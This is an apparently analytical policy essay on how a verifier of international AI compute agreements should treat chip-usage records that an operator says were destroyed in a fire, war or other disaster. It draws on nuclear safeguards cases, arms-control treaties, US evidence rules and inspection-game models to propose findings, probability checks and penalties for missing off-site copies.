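If a cloud provider claimed that a fire had devastated one of its public cloud regions, but no customer or network monitor had noticed an outage, the claim would almost certainly be false. A lack of outage reports is little evidence against the same claim from a company that trains its own models in its own building, because the company has no tenants to post status updates, few public websites to go offline and, if it is privately owned, no duty to notify a stock exchange. Such sites are also where a forbidden training run is most likely to take place.

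Power readings, satellite images and fire-service logs may still exist for a data center whose chip usage records were reportedly destroyed. An oversight agreement could make up for some of the missing evidence by requiring a fast power meter that sends its data straight to the verifier, and by having the operator consent in advance to the release of its electricity, fuel and purchasing records.

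| Source | Did the event happen? | When? | How far did it reach? | How busy were the chips before it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | Shows a loss of power, not its cause | To within 15 minutes or an hour of the power cut | Only if rooms or buildings have separate meters | Rough upper limit |
| Fast meter with data stored off-site | Shows a loss of power, not its cause | To within a second of the power cut | Only if rooms or buildings have separate meters | Rough upper limit, and probably whether they were training |
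| Heat-detecting satellites | Large fires only | Minutes to hours | No | No |
| Satellite photographs | Visible outside damage | Usually days | Roofs and walls only | No |
| Network measurements | Shows an outage, not its cause | Usually minutes | Services offline, not servers destroyed | No |
| Customers and tenants | Yes, if they had services or equipment there | Hours to days | Their own services or equipment | Rented chips only |
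| Fire-service log | Yes, if someone called | Minutes | Rooms that crews saw | No |
| Stock-exchange notice | Operator's own statement | Usually the day | Seldom | No |
| Hardware orders | Weak support | No | Number of machines replaced | No |

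## How nuclear inspectors and courts treat records lost in disasters

A verifier may examine the site and every outside source and still not know for certain why records are missing. Nuclear inspectors, arms-control negotiators and courts have all faced this problem. Nuclear inspectors withhold their assurance until a state accounts for its material, whoever caused the loss. US federal courts penalize a party for losing electronic records only if it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and they reserve the harshest penalties for deliberate loss. A European treaty on tanks and aircraft let states count accidental losses, but only up to a fixed limit.

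### Special reports and continuity of knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert uranium or plutonium from civilian use to weapons. Under this system, known as safeguards, each state declares how much material it has and where, and inspectors compare the declarations with their own measurements. Most states' agreements with the agency follow INFCIRC/153, a model from the early 1970s.

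Paragraph 68 of the model requires a state to send a special report without delay if an unusual incident leads it to believe it has lost, or may have lost, more than an agreed amount of nuclear material. The state must also send one if containment changes unexpectedly, such as when a wall breaks, in a way that would have let someone remove material without permission.

A state must therefore report before it knows whether anything is missing. A similar rule for AI data centers would require an operator to report a fire that left a storage room open to passers-by, even if the operator believed that every drive was still there. National rules pass the duty on to companies. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.36 Special reports* requires the companies it covers to report either kind of incident immediately by telephone.

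Under the model agreement, the agency can ask a state to clarify its special report and can carry out a special inspection to check it, so the report alone doesn't settle what happened.

Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and seals to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the nuclear material is and what people do with it. They don't need to measure a container's contents again if its seal is intact, but if a camera fails or someone breaks the seal, they have lost continuity and must remeasure.

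### Karaj, 2021: a camera without its recording

A workshop in Karaj, west of Tehran, made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Four IAEA cameras monitored it under the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran stopped carrying out its side of the deal in February 2021. The cameras continued recording after that, but Iran kept the recordings. In late May, Iran declined to extend this arrangement and promised only to keep the existing data for up to another month, according to IAEA (2021). An attack damaged the workshop in June. Iran blamed Israel, and satellite images showed pieces of the roof missing.

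Inspectors did not see the cameras until 4 September. The attack had destroyed one and severely damaged a second, but the other two looked intact. In a report quoted by Bloomberg (2021), the agency noted that the destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were not among the remains. It wrote to Iran on 6 September to demand them.

The IAEA also wanted to install new cameras before the Karaj workshop resumed production. On 12 September, Iran and the agency agreed that inspectors could service the agency's equipment in Iran and replace its storage media. Iran then let them do so everywhere except at Karaj. When inspectors went there on 26 September, Iran refused to let them into the workshop, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021).

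Iran argued that the agreement had never covered Karaj and that its cooperation was not legally required. It also said that its security services were investigating whether the attackers had used the agency's cameras. The agency replied in its November report, IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). It said that the agreement had excluded no location, and that the cameras were commercial models that it checked on delivery and kept under control from then on. It offered to let Iranian officials examine the cameras with inspectors present.

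The dispute over access ended in December. IAEA (2022) reports that the agency gave Iran a sample camera to examine, under terms agreed on 15 December, and had installed new cameras at Karaj by the end of the month. An operator that suspects that a verifier's network tap helped an attacker could similarly examine an identical spare.

The December deal did not resolve the separate question of the missing recording. The Daily Times reported that when the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was asked whether the storage unit could have vanished in the attack, he replied, "We have doubts about that." Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site* reported that an unnamed Iranian official insisted the attack had destroyed the unit.

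Grossi had reason to doubt this. Inspectors had received the remains of the camera but not even fragments of the parts that held the evidence. However, Iran did not show inspectors the cameras until more than two months after the attack, and had already removed them from the workshop. By then someone could have swept up the fragments with the rubble or taken an undamaged storage unit. Inspectors had no way to tell which, though they might have if they had seen the camera where it fell.

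The agency does not appear to have published a finding on what happened to the recording. As of September 2022, IAEA (2022) reported only that the incident had damaged some of the agency's equipment and that data had been lost. Iran had meanwhile moved the workshop's machines to its Natanz site, and inspectors found them still under the agency's seals in April 2022 (IAEA 2022). The seals showed that nobody was using the machines at that point, but not how many parts the machines had made before.

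That gap has grown. In June 2026 the agency still could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because it had been unable to check the workshops since February 2021. Iran's general refusal of access contributed much more to this than one missing recording did.

### Fukushima: material that nobody could reach

The March 2011 tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Inspectors could not count the melted fuel because radiation kept everyone away from it. The radiation also made theft very unlikely, since removing the fuel would take remote-controlled machinery and years of work.

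The IAEA and Japan set up a task force in 2012 to work out other ways of checking the fuel. Inspectors used cameras and radiation monitors around the damaged reactors to detect any attempt to remove fuel, and visited at short notice. Because they also had figures for how much fuel each reactor held before the accident, they could conclude that the material was still there without measuring it.

As workers cleared parts of the site, ordinary counting became possible again. By the end of 2014 they had removed more than 1,500 fuel assemblies from the storage pool of reactor 4, which had no fuel in its core during the accident. Removing the melted fuel will take far longer. The plant's owner estimates its total mass at about 880 tonnes, and workers retrieved the first sample, weighing less than a gram, in November 2024.

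Throughout this period, the agency concluded that Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It could accept the uncertainty from an unmeasured quantity because Japan cooperated and the fuel was nearly impossible to move. Inspectors may be able to seal off a burned room full of AI chips in the same way, which would help them count the chips but not determine what the chips computed before the fire.

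### Ukraine: a broken link and a surviving recording

Within two weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna stopped receiving data from the agency's monitoring equipment at Chornobyl and the Zaporizhzhia power plant, two nuclear sites that Russian forces had seized.

Losing the connection is less serious than losing the recordings, because the equipment also stores data on site, and inspectors can collect it later if the power lasts and nobody interferes. Neither condition was certain, since Chornobyl was cut off from the grid for several days in March and armed troops controlled both sites.

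Russian forces left Chornobyl at the end of March, and the agency sent technicians and restored the link. At Zaporizhzhia the connection failed more than once, but the agency has kept staff at the plant since September 2022. It has reported finding nothing in Ukraine that would raise a proliferation concern. Safeguards data are confidential, so outsiders can't check how much of the data stored during the interruptions the inspectors recovered.

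The results in Karaj and Ukraine differed partly because of where the copies were kept. In Ukraine, the agency already had everything sent before the link broke. At Karaj, Iran held the recordings, so the attack could destroy months of evidence at once. This is a strong reason for a verifier of AI chips to receive digests continuously rather than collect them at inspections.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

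On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on the morning of the planned visit, which never took place. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from the country by the end of the month.

On the first day of the attacks, Iran said it would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. The IAEA replied that Iran had to declare any transfer (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, IAEA, 2025). Material could therefore have been destroyed, buried or moved, and inspectors had no record showing which had happened.

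The agency did have a good estimate of what had been there. It calculated a stock of 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium as of 13 June 2025, using Iran's declarations, earlier inspections and the plants' past operating records. The most sensitive part was 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, so only the remaining 8 kilograms were estimated from operating records. These figures come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, a June 2026 report to the agency's board.

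In November 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge at the bombed sites in Iran, and that Iran was still required to submit a special report on them despite the attacks. The IAEA's November report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), gives the agency's goal as checking highly enriched uranium often enough to detect the diversion of roughly one bomb's worth within a month. By that November, inspectors had not seen Iran's highly enriched uranium for five months.

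Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, and Iran had promised to send the report as soon as possible. Iran abandoned the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's stockpile. In February 2026 Iran wrote that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would conflict with its security. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

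Like a data-center operator in wartime, Iran has a legitimate reason for secrecy. Physical damage is a weaker excuse, because Iran has not even sent a written report, which would not require inspectors to enter a damaged building. In the months before June 2026, it also gave inspectors no access to ten declared facilities that the 2025 attacks had not damaged, though it did allow inspections at the Bushehr power plant.

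In September 2026 Iran's ambassador said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied, in a statement published by the UK government (2026), that the IAEA had repeatedly found no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out. These countries are parties to the dispute, and one of them had bombed the sites. Still, if a data-center operator calls a building too dangerous to enter, a verifier could ask an independent engineer to check.

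The agency has not accused Iran of diverting the uranium. Its board's June 2026 resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), notes that the agency reported it could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the material it was unable to verify. Even without a finding of guilt, the state loses the assurance that safeguards exist to provide.

On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The vote was not a penalty for records lost in the bombing, because the board's own resolution dates the finding of non-compliance behind it to 12 June 2025, the day before the first strike. That finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years, as Al-Monitor (2026) also reports. The Arms Control Association instead dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access after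 the strikes. The board did later criticize the lack of access, but as a further failure.

The matter was still unresolved in November 2026. Inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites, and the agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency that month that monitoring talks could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, though it said it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Russia and China, which can veto Security Council action, opposed the referral.

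Seventeen months after the first strikes, there was still no report, despite a clear legal duty to provide one. An AI agreement that copied paragraph 68 word for word could fail in the same way if the operator were a powerful state, or if members of the enforcement body protected it.

### A limit on accidents in conventional arms control

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that each member could keep. States over the limits had to get rid of the surplus, usually by destroying it at a declared site. To destroy a tank by cutting, they had to sever the gun barrel and sections of the hull at specified points, so that nobody could repair it.

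If a tank burned in an accident, other states had not seen the destruction and might suspect that the tank still existed. The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* let a state count such a loss toward its required reductions on these conditions:

- The state had to notify all the other members within seven days, giving the type of equipment, the date, the approximate location and the circumstances.
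- Within 90 days of that notice it had to provide documentary evidence, such as an investigation report.
- If anything about the accident was ambiguous, the reduction did not count as complete until the members had resolved the matter.
- Accidents could account for no more than 1.5% of the maximum holdings that the state had declared for that category.

A state that had declared 10,000 tanks could therefore count at most 150 as accidental losses. Any further accidents, even genuine ones, would not reduce the number it had to destroy. The limit was unfair to a state that had many real accidents, but it also kept such a state from using invented accidents to hide more than 150 tanks.

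The rule applied whether or not anyone had been careless, so a tank lost through bad maintenance counted the same as one struck by lightning. This avoided arguments about fault, which other states could hardly have judged from outside.

The Austrian research institute oiip (2025) calls the treaty "defunct". The protocol's text shows what states were willing to sign, but not how well the accident rule worked in practice.

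Copying the 1.5% limit for AI chips would leave too much computing unaccounted for. For a cluster of 10,000 H100s, 1.5% of a year's chip-hours equals about 5.5 days of running the whole cluster. At 40% utilization, that is 1.9 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice the limit on a training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A limit stated in operations would be safer than a percentage, which allows larger operators to lose more.

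### US courts and Rule 37(e)

In US federal lawsuits, each side must preserve relevant evidence once it expects litigation. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in force in its present form since December 2015, governs what happens when electronic records disappear anyway. A judge works through a series of questions:

1. Should the party have preserved the records for the lawsuit?
2. Did it lose them because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them?
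3. Is it impossible to restore or replace them from another source?

If the answer to any of these is no, the rule provides no penalty. If all three answers are yes and the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures that go no further than needed to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear how the records were lost.

A judge may impose the most severe measures only after also finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost records were unfavorable to the party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party.

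According to the drafting committee's official note, the rule does not apply if records disappear despite reasonable steps to preserve them. The note's examples of events outside a party's control include a flooded computer room, a failed cloud service and a malicious software attack. But the committee added that courts may need to consider how far the party knew of such risks and protected against them.

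A flood does not fully excuse the loss of records. If the South Korean government's document store had been evidence in a US lawsuit, a judge would probably have asked why the only copy was kept in the same room as the batteries, even if nobody could have foreseen the sparks that started the fire.

In *Shaffer v. Gaither* (2016), a federal court in North Carolina considered a small accident in which a plaintiff lost text messages when the phone that held them broke. The court thought that she and her lawyers had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the messages, because they knew a lawsuit was likely and had apparently left them only on the phone. But it declined to dismiss her case. It was not persuaded that she had meant to destroy the messages, and people who had read them could testify about them.

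Before 2015, some federal courts let juries presume that records a party lost through carelessness would have hurt its case. The federal rules committee rejected that approach because carelessly lost records might have helped either side. But a party that deliberately destroys records probably expects them to hurt its case.

That reasoning applies well to a single accidental gap in AI usage records. It is less convincing for an operator that has repeatedly ignored a duty to send copies elsewhere, since such an operator may want to be able to lose records when that is useful. A verifier would also have more trouble proving intent than a litigant, who can usually question the other side's employees under oath and demand their emails.

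### Who must prove what

| Rule | Who must prove what | Whether fault matters | What replaces the lost record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | The state must account for its material; the IAEA need not prove diversion to withhold its assurance | Not for the duty to report and give access | New measurements, with seals and cameras until they are possible |
| Conventional arms treaty | The state claiming an accident must document it | No | An investigation report, accepted only up to the 1.5% limit |
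| Rule 37(e) | Usually the party seeking a penalty must show that the other side lost relevant records; the harshest penalties require a finding of intent | Yes | Other copies and testimony |

The rules differ largely because the IAEA and courts have different decisions to make. The IAEA needs to know whether the nuclear material is still in peaceful use, and a real accident leaves that as uncertain as a staged one would. A court has to decide whether to punish someone or change the outcome of a case, so ignoring how the loss happened would be unjust.

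An AI verifier may need to tell other governments that it can't confirm what 10,000 chips did in April, which requires no proof of wrongdoing. To accuse the operator of destroying the records, it needs evidence closer to what a court would demand. If it keeps the two decisions separate, it can avoid punishing an honest operator for a fire without having to assume that the chips' use that month was innocent.

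### Why past computation can't be measured again

Nuclear inspectors can often fill a gap in their records because the material itself lasts. If they entered the tunnels at Isfahan and found all 440.9 kilograms of the uranium, they could weigh it and measure its enrichment, and the 17 months without cameras would matter much less. If they found 300 kilograms, they would know to look for the other 140.9. Bombing makes this harder because some of the uranium may be scattered or buried, but it still exists.

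Computation leaves behind no comparable quantity to measure. An inspector who found all 10,000 chips intact after a fire could rule out theft. But unless the chips had kept a count of their own computation, the inspector could not tell whether they had spent April training a forbidden model.

A training run leaves behind the model's weights, but even a very large model's weights fit on a single drive and are easy to copy. Finding the weights of a forbidden model would therefore be strong evidence of a violation, though a search that turned up nothing would be very weak evidence of compliance.

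Centrifuge parts are a closer comparison to AI chip usage than uranium is. At Karaj, the agency wanted a record of what machines had produced over several months, and the finished parts were small enough to hide. The sealed machines were still there, as chips might be after a fire, but inspectors could not tell from them how many parts they had made. Inspectors who later gained full access to Iran could still count its centrifuges and compare the total with its purchases of materials.

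Courts have a different advantage, because someone else often has a copy of a lost email and witnesses can remember a conversation. A verifier couldn't reconstruct a trillion chip operations from anyone's memory. Engineers could testify about which model they were training, but the verifier would have to rely on people whose employer might be hiding the answer.

If the code and data for April's declared work survive, a verifier can still rerun some of it and check the result against the electricity readings, though this might not rule out undeclared work. For AI chips, a copy of the records made before the disaster is therefore much more useful than the right to inspect afterwards.

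## Reaching a finding and dealing with the gap

Once a verifier has examined the site and collected outside records, it has to judge the operator's account and decide how to treat the period with missing records. Simple arithmetic with odds can help it judge the account, though some of the numbers will be guesses. The fairest basis for a penalty is probably the operator's failure to keep a copy elsewhere, whatever destroyed the original records.

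### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Damage at the site | The missing records | Outside records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest loss | Covers the drives that held the records | No longer a gap than the copying schedule allows, unless copying had failed | Confirm the event; power use fits the declared work |
| Invented disaster | None, or too slight to ruin drives | Whatever the operator needs to hide | No emergency call, outage or repair order of the right size |
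| Exaggerated loss | Stops short of some of the drives | Include records from undamaged rooms | Confirm a smaller event |
| Later deletion | Real, but some drives still work | Deletion times fall after the event | Confirm the event; logins or door entries follow it |
| Deliberate disaster | Often starts near the records | Copies may stop before the event | Power use may exceed the declared work |

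A burned hall is consistent with four of the five explanations, so it does little to distinguish between them. Files deleted from a working drive two days after the fire are strong evidence that someone deleted the records later, though an automatic purge script could also have removed them. If copying stopped a month before the fire, the disaster may have been deliberate, but a broken network link could also have stopped the copying.

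### A worked example

Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s reports that a data-center fire destroyed its usage records for the previous 30 days. The agreement required hourly copies to the operator's own second site, so it should have lost little more than an hour of records. The verifier has confirmed the fire, and the data center's power readings match the workload the operator says it ran.

The verifier can start with the odds that such a claim is honest and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. All three numbers here are assumptions:

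- Before considering the gap and the power readings, the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of an honest loss over all the false explanations together.
- The 30-day gap is 30 times likelier under concealment. That would be right if 60% of concealing operators left such a gap, and 2% of honest ones had a copying failure that nobody had noticed for a month.
- The matching power data is 6 times likelier under honesty. That would be right if it turned up in 90% of honest cases and 15% of dishonest ones.

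20 × (1 ÷ 30) × 6 = 4

The odds are now 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that the operator is honest. If the starting odds had been 5 to 1, the same evidence would have left them at 1 to 1, or 50%.

| Starting odds | Gap likelier under concealment | Power data likelier under honesty | Final odds | Chance of an honest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 30 times | 6 times | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 to 1 | 30 times | 6 times | 1 to 1 | 50% |
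| 20 to 1 | 30 times | 2 times | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 20 to 1 | 10 times | 6 times | 12 to 1 | 92% |

The ratio of 6 is probably too generous for a power meter alone. As Kimpson and colleagues point out, a meter can raise an alarm only when a site uses too much energy. An operator can avoid the alarm by running its declared work more efficiently than the verifier expects and using the saved energy for hidden work. A ratio of 6 is easier to defend if the verifier can also rerun some of the declared work.

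Nobody has a history of such claims to base the starting odds on. Two governments that agree about every piece of evidence could start from odds of 20 to 1 and 5 to 1 and end at probabilities of 80% and 50%. The verifier should therefore publish the ratios it used and its reasons for them, so that each government can do the calculation from its own starting odds.

One decisive fact can matter more than the starting odds. If a network company's logs showed that the copying link failed on the day the copies stopped, and that was 10 times more likely if the loss was honest, the odds of an honest loss would rise from 4:1 to 40:1 (98%). If the verifier instead found deletions made after the fire, and those were 100 times more likely if the operator was concealing something, the chance of an honest loss would fall to 4%.

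### Mistakes that distort the odds

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. A meter reading and the electricity bill calculated from it count as one piece of evidence. A verifier that counted both would multiply by 6 twice and get odds of 24 to 1, or 96%, instead of 80%. The same mistake can hurt an honest operator. If one broken link stopped the copying of both usage records and door-access logs, counting two separate gaps would cut the estimated chance of an honest loss from 80% to 12%.

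Proof of a fire rules out an invented disaster, but it doesn't show that the fire destroyed the records. If a quarter of false claims involved invented disasters, confirming the fire would raise the odds that a claim is true from 15:1 to only 20:1. An insurance payment or a satellite photograph of a burned roof has the same limitation.

It is also a mistake to infer guilt just because an accident that destroys exactly the records an inspector wants is rare. Major fires strike roughly one data center in 10,000 each year, but operators who use a disaster to hide records are presumably rare too, so the verifier has to compare the two rates. If an accident destroyed records at one site in 20,000 each year, and an operator used a disaster to hide records at one site in 400,000, an accident would still be 20 times as likely. The second rate is a pure guess, and it should be higher for an operator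 the verifier already had reason to suspect.

### Four possible findings

The percentage makes a poor public verdict because it depends so much on the starting odds. Financial auditors use graded opinions instead. Under IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705* (2026), an Irish auditing standard, an auditor who can't fully approve a company's accounts has three options. A qualified opinion covers a limited problem, an adverse opinion means the accounts are wrong in ways that affect them as a whole, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion.

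A verifier of AI chips could use four findings:

| Finding | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Confirmed loss | A source outside the operator's control confirms the event, the damage covers the drives, digests or other evidence show that the records existed, and the gap fits the copying schedule |
| Confirmed event with unexplained gap | The same proof of the event, but more records are missing than it should have destroyed, and nothing proves deletion |
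| Unresolved | The verifier could not establish whether an event destroyed the records, because it lacked access or the evidence conflicts |
| Contradicted | At least two independent pieces of evidence are incompatible with the operator's account, and the operator has had a chance to answer them |

The operator in the worked example would receive the second finding whether a government put the chance that the operator was honest at 80% or 50%. None of the four findings means that the operator followed the rules on training.

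Governments will probably press for a yes or a no, but a verifier must be free to answer "unresolved". Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove this for automated systems that monitor networks of machines. If a machine reports an incriminating event and an adversary blocks the message, the monitor receives exactly the same messages as it would if the event had never happened. A monitor that must answer yes or no by a deadline will therefore be wrong in one of the two cases. Raising an alarm at every gap would only replace false all-clears with false accusations.

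Kekatos and colleagues assume that the adversary can suppress messages but not forge them. An AI operator might do both, which would leave a verifier worse off than in the proof. The proof also depends on the deadline, since a monitor that can wait may receive the missing evidence later. An unresolved finding should therefore list the evidence that would settle it and set a date for review, perhaps in six months.

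The same research implies that proving a violation takes less evidence than proving compliance. One genuine record of a forbidden training run is enough to show a violation, even if every other record was destroyed. The verifier needs to account for nearly all of the chips' time to show that no such run took place.

### What to assume about the missing period

US air-pollution rules have a method for filling gaps in records. Most power plants that burn fossil fuels must measure their emissions continuously, and when a monitor fails, the plant must report an estimate. According to EPA (2021), the US Environmental Protection Agency's review of these estimates, a plant fills a short, infrequent gap with the average of the valid hours on either side. For long or frequent gaps, it may have to report the highest level possible. The sulfur dioxide rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal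 regulations) requires this maximum when a monitor has supplied valid data less than 80% of the time.

The government uses plants' reported emissions to enforce limits, so plants don't want to overreport and have a reason to keep their monitors working. From 2015 to 2019, only 0.6% of operating hours had missing or invalid data. The EPA doesn't compare these plants with others under a more lenient rule, so this figure doesn't show how much of the reliability came from the penalty.

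The 10,000 chips in the example could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days at the assumed peak speed of 10^15 per second each, or 1.0 × 10^25 at a more realistic 40% utilization. Both figures are far above the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and his coauthors. A power plant can cover an overestimate of its emissions by buying more allowances, but a data-center operator has no similar option under a ban on large training runs. It is better to use the maximum to decide how much further checking the gap needs than to treat it as a fact, which would make every long gap a violation. If an agreement gave each operator a yearly computing budget, the verifier could also deduct the unexplained amount from that budget.

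The operator can then use other records to lower the figure, which applies Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting to the gap. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. At 40% utilization, about 694,000 chip-hours are enough for 10^24 operations, so the operator would have to account for more than 90% of the chip-hours to rule out a prohibited run. Suppose invoices and customers' own logs cover 6,000 of the chips. The other 4,000 could still have performed about 4.1 × 10^24 operations, and the verifier would need job schedules, reruns or separate power readings for them.

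If too much remains unexplained, the verifier can look beyond the burned building. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with requests for clarification and then a focused investigation. In that investigation, the verifier might check a larger random sample of chips, sites and employees than usual. It could then use more intrusive methods. A compliance test that normally gives only a yes or no could release more information, and inspectors might eventually read the operator's code.

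Inspectors at the operator's other sites should look for copies of weights, training data and job schedules that mention the burned cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten found that six of the eight proposals they compared provide for challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a place they suspect. The verifier could also examine the training records of the operator's later models. If a model were much more capable than its declared training could explain, the operator might have built it from weights trained during the gap, or might have found a better training method. This check would miss a forbidden model that stays unused.

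The timing of extra visits also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector with a limited number of visits and an opponent who can count them. If the inspector commits in advance to a suitable random schedule, the opponent's best choice is to obey the rules as long as visits remain. With three visits over 12 months, and a penalty as large as the gain from an undetected violation, the paper's formula gives a 22% chance of a visit in the first month. The opponent can safely cheat after the last visit, so the verifier should keep adding more. The model assumes that a visit always reveals a violation under way, which is optimistic for AI training.

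An operator that can't explain a gap should have to report more closely afterward. For example, for a year it could send digests every minute instead of every hour and restore randomly chosen copies each month while inspectors watch. Each digest should carry a running number. Kekatos and colleagues show that if number 502 arrives and 501 doesn't, the verifier knows that 501 existed. But the verifier can't detect a loss at the end of a series this way, so each chip also needs to report at fixed intervals how many digests it has produced.

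A more drastic option is to switch off the surviving chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a provision in the draft treaty for powering down hardware whose use nobody can verify and continuously checking that it stays off. Baker and colleagues would reserve such pauses for extreme cases because of their cost. A pause makes sense if the surviving chips could continue a forbidden training run, but it doesn't help establish what happened in the month before the fire.

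### Excusing losses, penalizing them or requiring copies

If an agreement excused every loss caused by a disaster, operators would have a reason to report false ones. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI development, and the model can be used to estimate the effect. In Gan's illustrative example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country. Advancing in secret is worth 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if it does and resumes the race. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating doesn't pay when

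p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32%. Now suppose that half of the cheaters who were detected could escape the consequences by blaming a disaster. The chance of detection would have to double to 64%. Even without that excuse, 68% of secret advances would succeed at Gan's threshold, so a verifier worried about a single dangerous run should aim higher.

Penalizing every loss would remove the benefit of a false claim, avoid the need to decide who was at fault, and give operators a strong reason to prevent fires. But it would also punish victims of accidents, which can weaken deterrence by making compliance less attractive. If a compliant country in Gan's example had a 10% chance of losing the agreement through a false finding, cooperation would be worth only 2.35, and the required chance of detection would rise from 32% to 39%. Gan assumes that findings are always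 true but acknowledges that false ones could make agreement harder.

A middle course is to treat the missing off-site copy as the violation, and not the disaster.

| Case | Excuse disaster losses | Penalize all losses | Penalize missing copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fire, copies up to date | No penalty | Penalty | No penalty |
| Real fire, copying had failed for 30 days | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty for the 30 days |
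| Operator stops copying, trains in secret and burns the records | No penalty unless exposed | Penalty | Penalty for the missing days, and more if exposed |
| Operator copies false records, then burns the originals | No penalty unless exposed | Penalty | No penalty unless exposed |

This rule protects a careful operator, and it works even if nobody learns how the fire began. An operator with 30 days of missing copies has broken the rule whether or not it was hiding anything. The rule is weakest in the last case, because a complete set of false copies satisfies it. Detecting false copies requires network taps, reruns and power readings.

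The size of the penalty is hard to set. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) models nuclear inspections as games in which an operator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected and suffers a fixed loss when inspectors find it. The operator obeys the rules if the expected time to detection is shorter than the loss divided by the gain per month. For example, if secret training were worth $10 million a month and detection cost the operator $30 million, inspectors would have to find the training in less than three months on average. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that in many applications people can estimate such gains and losses only very roughly, or not at all.

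A company could treat a small fixed fine as part of the cost of keeping a run secret. Renting 10,000 chips for 30 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost $14.4 million, and a company willing to spend that on a forbidden run might not mind a $1 million fine. The penalty should therefore grow with the number of unrecorded chip-hours, and for the largest gaps it could include losing permission to run big clusters. An operator that reports a copying failure within a day and stops the affected chips should pay nothing, because a fine would give it a reason to hide the failure and hope that no disaster followed.

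Baker and colleagues instead propose applying part of a penalty, or applying it with some probability, when a violation is uncertain. This would deter an operator from building up a large violation out of many ambiguous ones. In the worked example, however, four out of five penalized operators would have concealed nothing. A penalty for missing copies avoids that problem because the verifier can be certain that the copies are missing.

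The parties should announce the rule before any disaster happens. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses the advantage an inspector can gain by declaring a strategy first and committing to it. An operator that knows it will be held responsible for missing copies, whatever the cause, has less to gain from starting a fire.

### Leniency in war and for small operators

In a war, an operator may be unable to keep copies of its records safe however hard it tries, as the strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf showed. Punishing the operator would add to the damage done by the attacker. An agreement could suspend penalties for gaps that begin with an attack, but not for copies that were already missing before it.

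A government at war also has unusually strong reasons to train military AI in secret, so leniency should cover only the penalty. The verifier should still report that it can't account for the chips, and it could still require digests.

One argument for leniency toward small operators is that they can hide less. At 40% utilization, 100 H100s would need about 289 days to perform 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit, so a 30-day gap in their records covers about a tenth of that. A penalty based on unrecorded chip-hours would automatically be a hundred times smaller for 100 chips than for 10,000 with the same gap. A treaty body could also pay for shared storage, so that small operators could no longer use its cost as an excuse for losing records. But if ten small operators reported lost records in the same month, the verifier should examine the claims together, because their chips could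 have worked on one distributed training run.

### Repeated claims and false accusations

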